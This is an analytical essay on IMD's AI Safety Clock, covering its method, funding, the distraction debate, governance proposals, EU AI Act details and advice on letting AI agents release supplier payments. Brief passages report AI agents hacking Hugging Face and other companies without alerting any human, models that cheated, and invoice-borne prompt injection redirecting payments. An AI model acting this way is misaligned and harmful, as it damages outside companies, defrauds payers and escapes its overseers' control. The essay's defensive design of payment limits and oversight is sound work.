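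The Bulletin has a record of doing that. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted eight moves back and 16 forward by 2022, and three more since then bring the forward moves to 19. (Mawson (2026), in *'AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight'*, gives a figure of 18 from Wikipedia, which seems to omit one forward move.) The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* gives a reason for each move. Five of the eight moves back followed arms treaties, including the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A government that wants the Doomsday Clock moved back therefore has a fair idea of what to do. IMD has set no such precedent, though its clock is only two years old.

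The Bulletin's number is still not scientific. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original seven minutes for a magazine cover because "it suited my eye". The Globe Post (2020) called the clock "a remarkably unscientific medium for representing civilizational threats", and Gizmodo Australia, a sister site of the outlet that criticized IMD, wrote that the clock's measurement "has always been arbitrary and its purpose political".

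Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* makes the most specific complaint, that the Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and moved back to 12 the next year, although the Cold War was far from over. The objection to the 1963 move is unfair, since the superpowers had just signed the test ban. The objection about the crisis is harder to answer, because the clock's setting did not change in response to the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War. A clock that people reset only occasionally will miss short crises, and IMD's has the same weakness.

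Another worry is that alarming people does damage in itself. Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* argues that a pre-emptive attack becomes easier to justify when people believe their nation is under threat. Similarly, fear of what AI a rival might build could persuade a government to build it first. IMD says its clock is meant "to raise awareness, not alarm", but it can't control how people react. The Clock is probably too obscure for this to matter much.

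Gizmodo was therefore right that IMD has weaker backing than the Bulletin, but wrong to imply that good research on nuclear weapons shows where to put a minute hand. The Bulletin's real advantages are expertise and openness about who decides. IMD could match the openness immediately by publishing the names of the people who decide, but building the expertise would take longer because management scholars run the Clock.

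Gizmodo also argued against AI doom by quoting a Bulletin article, which warned that debates about AI "risk an overly narrow threat focus". Since then the Bulletin has named AI among the reasons for its clock's closest setting to midnight. Its January statement discussed armies adopting AI, AI-designed pathogens and disinformation, but didn't mention AI escaping human control, the danger that IMD's clock is about.

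### The Saudi money

Gizmodo wrote that the Clock has "money from Saudi Arabia". It noted that TONOMUS had funded Wade's position and that TONOMUS's parent, NEOM, had promised robot dinosaurs and an artificial moon. It concluded that nobody should expect Gizmodo to take Wade seriously. The argument is incomplete because Gizmodo never explained how the money might have changed the Clock's reading.

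IMD replies with a notice under its updates of December 2024 and September 2025. The notice distances TONOMUS from the authors' views, which IMD says were developed "in accordance with the principles of academic freedom". When IMD announced the grant, Wade said that the centre could work "freely and independently", although TONOMUS got half the seats on its advisory board. The notice is useful, but it states a policy and can't show that everyone followed it. It also protects the sponsor at least as much as the reader, since it mainly disclaims TONOMUS's responsibility for what the professors wrote.

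It isn't clear what TONOMUS would have wanted from the Clock. The company was selling AI for cities, and a dial that made AI look immensely powerful might have helped its products seem impressive. But Wade used the launch to call for a global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and for kill switches in AI systems, so a technology company seeking friendly publicity could have paid for something more favourable.

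Outsiders can't see IMD's contract or correspondence with its sponsor, which would be good evidence of influence if they let the sponsor review drafts or discussed where to put the hand. Outsiders can check whether IMD treated its sponsor's projects more gently than similar ones. NEOM planned to run a city with AI, a clear case of putting AI into critical infrastructure. On the Clock page, IMD illustrates that danger with an American nuclear project and Chinese robots in power plants but doesn't mention NEOM, and the updates of December 2024 and September 2025 don't discuss it either. This is weak evidence of influence, because IMD left out plenty of other projects and NEOM was behind schedule. In March 2026, when the sponsor's name no longer appeared, IMD did mention Saudi Arabia, as a buyer of advanced American chips. The hand also kept moving towards midnight after the name disappeared,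 which is some evidence that TONOMUS wasn't responsible for the earlier moves.

IMD's own business is a more obvious conflict of interest. IMD advertises executive programmes in digital transformation and AI on the Clock page, and it benefits when executives believe that AI is very important, whoever pays for the professor's chair. This is a reason for IMD to publish the Clock's method, though it doesn't make the Clock dishonest.

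### Whether fear of extreme AI hides present harm

Gizmodo also argued that people who fear a machine apocalypse "aren't paying attention to the problems right in front" of them. It cited the water and electricity that language models consume, the badly paid workers in poor countries who help train them, and fake nude images of real people.

Wade's essay is only a partial example. He wrote that "it's not just the doomsday scenarios we should fear", and cited Russian bots in the 2016 American election and a 2022 deepfake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to call for surrender. He called these threats current, not theoretical, but mentioned none of the harms on Gizmodo's list.

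In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening stories about AI crowd out other concerns. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

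On a five-point scale, the frightening headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

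In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.051). In the larger third study, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the second study was therefore probably noise, though it's the result that critics of the Clock should want retested.

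The experiments count heavily against Gizmodo's claim, which was about what "you" pay attention to. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can give every danger a high score, but a regulator has a limited staff and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while IMD wants to keep people worried for years.

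Some defenders of talk about extreme risk go too far. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, is more careful. Its title refers to the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That is a good reason to discuss uncontrolled AGI, even if doing so took some time away from other problems, but the principle doesn't help anyone choose between setting the clock at 18 minutes and setting it at 25.

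### "Word calculators" after the events of 2026

Gizmodo also described doom-mongering about "word calculators" as "just another way to get people excited" about AI, and concluded that "it's all marketing at the end of the day". Investment and alarm did grow together, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made others worry about it.

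In October 2024 Gizmodo pointed to robot bartenders at a Tesla event that humans appeared to be controlling remotely. Two years later, its comparison of language models to calculators looks badly out of date. Millar writes that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face called themselves a "collective", and that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies' systems in May 2026. The OpenAI incident also doesn't look like a publicity stunt. According to Tang, OpenAI admitted in its report that its models had cheated before, and the problem came to light this time only because they had harmed an outside company.

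The warnings of September 2026 are weaker evidence than the break-ins, because warnings are easy to make. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by 2030. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the odds at more than 10% within ten years. Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He also wanted independent auditors to check AI companies, and the rivals who agreed with him included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

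Coxon's warning is the hardest to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his job, while the executives have given up little so far. In Bilanz's *Die KI-Angst lenkt von drängenderen Gefahren ab* (2026), Markus Diem Meier, who edits the Swiss business paper *Handelszeitung*, describes the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which all would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains most by promising restraint and racing ahead while the others keep their word. He accepts that marketing may play a part in the warnings but thinks it would be careless to dismiss them for that reason. By contrast, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes President Trump blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

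AI agents that hack companies are still a long way from ending humanity. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical paper from before these incidents, breaks the usual argument for extinction into three linked steps: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethal goals. The first step has since become somewhat more plausible. Meier notes that, by Anthropic's account, its Claude model now leads about a quarter of the research on the company's own models, up from less than 1% in February. The break-ins show that AI can already act against its makers' wishes, but not that it would wipe people out.

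Someone can accept all this and still share Gizmodo's concern about distraction. Meier takes the danger seriously and also worries, in the same article, that fear of the apocalypse will distract from more pressing risks.

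## What IMD tells executives and governments to do

IMD writes about two kinds of AI risk. The Clock is about the risk to humanity from AI that nobody controls, while most of what IMD publishes for executives is about risks to a company that uses AI, such as fraud, a fine or a project that never earns back its cost. A laboratory can profit from a model that endangers everyone, so advice that protects a company may do nothing to reduce the danger the Clock is meant to track, and some of it may add to that danger.

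### Wade's proposals for governments

Wade set out his proposals in autumn 2024, in his essay for TIME and then in an article for IMD. The most ambitious is an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. The new body would monitor the development of AGI, audit AI systems and "enforce compliance with safety protocols, much like the IAEA does". He argues that AI is a borderless technology, so a single country that develops AGI without safeguards could harm all the others.

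But the IAEA has little power over the countries that matter most. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their weapons and admit inspectors only where they choose to. If another country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but can't force it to comply. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency like it could inspect only countries with little role in AI while the United States and China exempted themselves, and by Wade's own argument one exempt country is enough for a disaster.

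AI is also harder to inspect. Uranium is difficult to enrich in secret, but anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it onto a drive. Training the largest models, however, requires enormous data centres, which inspectors could find. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert warns that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) are more hopeful in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, because the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the agency that polices the ban on chemical weapons. That agency may be a better model than the IAEA, since the ban applies to every member equally, and both the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles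 under the agency's inspection.

Wade also wants governments to coordinate their AI laws so that companies can't go "regulation shopping" by moving to whichever country has the loosest rules. The usual objection is that regulation makes a country less competitive. IMD quotes Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, who said he was "totally against regulating the technology" because it would hold Europe back.

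Klein's argument applies to a law that Europe passes alone. If every country had the same law, no country would lose business to another, so his argument is in effect a reason to coordinate. But governments aren't close to coordinating. IMD reported that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 meant to stop even American states from regulating AI. White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had still not worked out by September 2026 how to manage both safety and innovation.

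The EU has partly dealt with regulation shopping on its own. Its AI Act also covers companies based elsewhere if people use the output of their systems in the EU, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025), so a company can't escape the Act by moving to Texas and selling to Germany from there. It can still escape by not serving Europe at all, and an AI that gets out of control in a Texan laboratory could do harm even if the company has no European customers.

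Wade's remaining proposal is to build "kill-switches" into AI systems from the start, so that people can intervene when a system behaves unpredictably. This would be easier than agreeing on a treaty, and it would help with models that run only on their developers' servers. It wouldn't help much with openly released models, because anyone who downloads a copy can run it on their own machines and remove the switch. IMD itself noted that by the end of 2025, Chinese open models had more downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face than those of any other country. Even with a hosted model, somebody has to know when to use the switch, and in the OpenAI hacking incident none of the hundreds of agents tried to alert a human. Another problem is that hackers would look for these switches, which Wade also calls "backdoors".

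### Voluntary policies and the human in the loop

IMD doesn't think law alone is enough. On the Clock page, it argues that laws take years to pass, that they are only as effective as their implementation, and that the companies building the largest models have an equally critical role. IMD therefore tracks these companies' voluntary safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Wade asks companies to put risk experts on AI development teams from the start.

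IMD's general argument that voluntary guidelines can become law is good, but its example, California's SB 1047, was vetoed. IMD writes that the bill turned best practices "into legal requirements" by referring to NIST's guidelines. A better example now is SB 53, a narrower law that California passed in 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

A company can drop a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a policy is decent evidence of the company's current intentions, but it doesn't reliably predict what the company will do when a rival is ahead or a government threatens its contracts.

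IMD's best advice is about human oversight. Keeping a human "in the loop" means having a person supervise or approve what an AI system does. Regulators and companies often recommend it, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of some systems. IMD points out that the person can make mistakes, be biased or rely too heavily on the AI, and asks which human is in the loop, in what role, and at which point in the process.

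These are the right questions, because "a human approved it" can describe very different arrangements. A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion has a good chance of catching its errors, but a clerk who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day does not. IMD cites no cases, though the point is clear without them. It also creates a problem for the Clock, because if oversight can fail with a human in the loop, a very dangerous system could have a supervisor and so fall outside IMD's definition of uncontrolled AGI.

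### The EU rules and the errors in IMD's account

IMD makes two mistakes when it explains how the AI Act treats the largest models. It writes that the Act flags general-purpose models as "high-risk" when their training exceeds 10²⁵ "floating point operations per second". The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, and the Act's term for models above it is "systemic risk". "High-risk" is a separate category, mostly for particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

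The second error could mislead a manager, because the two sets of rules now follow different timetables. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone several of the Act's deadlines, according to Ethisphere's *EU AI Act compliance readiness*. The EU enacted the change in July as the AI Omnibus, according to IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union*. The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

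| Part of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | In force |
| Rules for general-purpose models | In force |
| New bans added by the 2026 amendments | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Toughest rules for high-risk systems | Delayed |

The date of the new bans comes from OneTrust's *Navigating the EU AI Act*, and the rest comes mainly from a guide that the consultancy Software Improvement Group updated in August. A manager who took IMD's wording literally would think the EU had postponed its rules for the most powerful models, but regulators are already enforcing them. Article 14, which IMD cites as a legal requirement for human oversight, is one of the rules for high-risk systems.

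Industry groups have complained about the pace and complexity of the Act, and digital-rights groups say the delay weakens people's protection. Companies still have reasons to prepare. According to Ethisphere, companies that supply or use AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most failures, and the maximum fine for giving regulators misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%.

IMD makes a better point about counting operations. A developer who replaced floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic could stay under the EU's threshold, and the drafters of SB 1047 had tried to close that gap by counting both. But the technique IMD mentions, quantization, mostly makes finished models cheaper to run, while the threshold applies to training, so the loophole is probably smaller than IMD implies. IMD's account of SB 1047 is confusing both on the Clock page and in TIME, where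 Wade reported the veto and then called the bill "California's AI safety law".

### What managers are told to do

I by IMD mostly tells executives how to adopt AI, and treats risk as part of doing that well. A good recent example is *Six new AI imperatives for every CEO and Board* (August 2026), which Faisal Hoque, an executive fellow at IMD, wrote with two partners at his consultancy, SHADOKA. They tell executives to approve an AI investment only if its guardrails are specified alongside the business case. They also want a full list of the AI systems a company depends on, an owner for each, and a credible exit path for any that affects a core decision. They advise boards to ask what work has changed instead of counting licences and pilots as progress.

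IMD cites a study of 6,000 senior executives in which 69% said their companies actively used AI and 90% reported no measurable effect on productivity. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that only about 5% of companies get substantial value from AI. This evidence doesn't establish IMD's conclusion that the failure lies in leadership rather than technology, because the numbers would look the same if the tools weren't yet good enough for most work, or if the gains took a few years to show.

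Hoque and his co-authors also argue that good governance speeds up innovation. Their evidence is that the top economies in IMD's competitiveness ranking, Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland, are among the most carefully governed. This would be a weak answer to Klein, because none of the three is in the EU and a sceptic could use the same ranking against the AI Act. Their case for exit paths is much better. The Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic that access to a company's models didn't let it dictate the terms of use, and a mid-sized manufacturer would have far less leverage.

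In IMD's *AI at board level*, Didier Cossin, founder and director of IMD's Global Board Center, advises boards to adopt formal reviews of high-risk uses and continuous monitoring of AI risks. In his checklist for IMD, he asks whether the board has widened the mandates of its risk and technology committees, and whether directors use AI as a thinking partner or defer to it passively. Abraham Lu also addresses passive deference in a March 2026 IMD article, where he says boards should ask how far AI may shape their judgement and how they would detect its errors. These suggestions are cheap to follow and hard to object to, so they don't need much evidence.

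Other writers for I by IMD deal with what can go wrong in daily operations. In June 2026, Mariia Bulycheva and Karl Schmedders argued in a piece on "rogue agents" that AI is effective only within strictly controlled boundaries. In April, Vsevolod Shabad had warned that companies' business cases for AI list many efficiency gains but underestimate the skills the companies lose. Another article's headline claimed that automating middle management "destroys critical ethical layer". That argument would have been a reason for the March Clock update to mention Amazon's management cuts. IMD's *The rise of AI and cyberattacks* tells directors that they need a crisis plan people have practised, and in it Öykü Işık, IMD's professor of cybersecurity, explains how to prepare.

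*The AI Shift*, IMD's white paper for the Clock's 18-minute reading, covers October 2025 to March 2026. It provides background to these articles more than guidance for managers.

I by IMD seems to have offered less on the law, or on whether AI development should slow down. In early December 2026, its page on AI promoted a five-stage model for using agents in procurement and an article on chief legal officers as architects of AI governance. It presented nothing as covering compliance with the AI Act or September's calls for a slowdown. Executives elsewhere had taken sides by then. Forsdick (2026) reports in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* that leaders at Anthropic and Microsoft in Europe had joined the calls, while Kumar (2026) opposed them in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*. A slowdown would affect any company whose plans depend on when better models arrive.

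### Giving AI agents access to payments

Suppose a manufacturer pays 400 supplier invoices a day, worth €2 million in total. Its board has to decide whether to let AI agents match each invoice to an order and release the money.

The Clock's reading of 18 minutes shows that IMD thought AI was more dangerous to humanity in March 2026 than in September 2025, but the board can't use it to work out how likely an agent is to pay a fraudster, how much an agent should be able to spend, or who should check. The sensible payment limits would be the same if the reading were 24 minutes or 10.

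The text that came with the reading is more useful. IMD reported that leaders at Davos had warned of AI agents becoming "insider threats" and had urged companies to give them "least-privilege" access, meaning only the access that a task requires. For example, an agent that matches invoices to orders needs to see both, but it doesn't need to be able to add suppliers or change bank account numbers. IMD also reported weaknesses in ChatGPT that attackers could exploit through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material that the AI reads. A fraudster could try this by adding white text to an invoice that tells the agent to pay a different account.

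IMD's *The AI reskilling paradox* adds a good rule about speed: "The more reversible the decision, the faster it should move." Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so the company should start slowly, perhaps by having agents propose payments and people release them for the first few months.

Executives can then use IMD's questions about the human in the loop to design the checks. If one employee had to approve all 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each and would soon be approving them without reading them. Suppose 350 of the invoices are for less than €500 each, and agents can pay these without approval if the supplier is already on file, up to €100,000 a day in total. The employee then has nearly ten minutes for each of the other 50. She should see these before the money leaves and be able to stop the agents altogether. This cuts the most the agents could lose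 in a day from €2 million to €100,000, provided the bank's software enforces the cap and the agents can't change it.

The World Economic Forum (2026) also argues for setting limits in advance, on the grounds that nobody can audit systems after the fact when they operate at machine speed. That claim is slightly overstated. A fraudster who sent a €499 invoice every day would stay under every limit here, but a person who checked a sample of small payments each week might well catch him.

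To follow the rest of IMD's advice, the company could make the finance chief responsible for the system, and it would write down how to pay suppliers if the AI provider withdrew its model. Staff would rehearse what to do when an agent goes wrong, including whom to call at the bank. Following Shabad's warning, the company would keep a few people who can still process payments by hand. The AI Act probably won't require any of this, because paying invoices isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

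This is a good plan for the company, but it would barely affect the danger the Clock tracks. If anything, IMD would count the project as a reason to move the Clock closer to midnight, since its September 2025 update did the same with Wells Fargo's decision to deploy agents.

### Selling courses to the same readers

Wade and Trantopoulos moved the Clock to 18 minutes on 16 March 2026, partly because AI agents had gone mainstream. Nine days later, they and Salvatore Cantale published an article for finance chiefs, which IMD introduced by saying that AI had become "critical to core financial and operating processes". IMD can honestly warn about AI's risks while teaching executives to use it, but it earns money from the teaching.

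IMD sells AI education alongside its advice. It advertised its AI programmes in the middle of the August article on six imperatives, the last of which tells boards to get "structured AI education". The web page for IMD's *Leading in the Age of AI*, a collection of articles from October 2026, links to an executive master's degree in AI and digital transformation. Speakers at an IMD event also gave executives reasons to take a course. One from IBM urged companies to put two or three uses of AI into practice that year, and IMD's José Parra Moyano said that some 80% of corporate AI projects fail because companies treat them as just another tech project.

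This conflict of interest matters more for some of the advice than for the rest. IMD gains little by telling a company to limit what its agents can do or to plan for losing a supplier, and the World Economic Forum also recommends setting constraints in advance. The claim that AI disappoints because leaders lack the right skills deserves much more suspicion, because IMD is a school for leaders with an interest in the claim being true, and the surveys behind it don't establish it.

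IMD's advice that companies adopt AI faster also deserves suspicion. In *The AI reskilling paradox*, IMD tells companies that lack urgency to set bold public targets, such as having AI assist with 20% of customer contacts within 12 months. A company could hit that target without improving its service. Hoque and his co-authors tell boards not to accept such numbers as evidence of progress.
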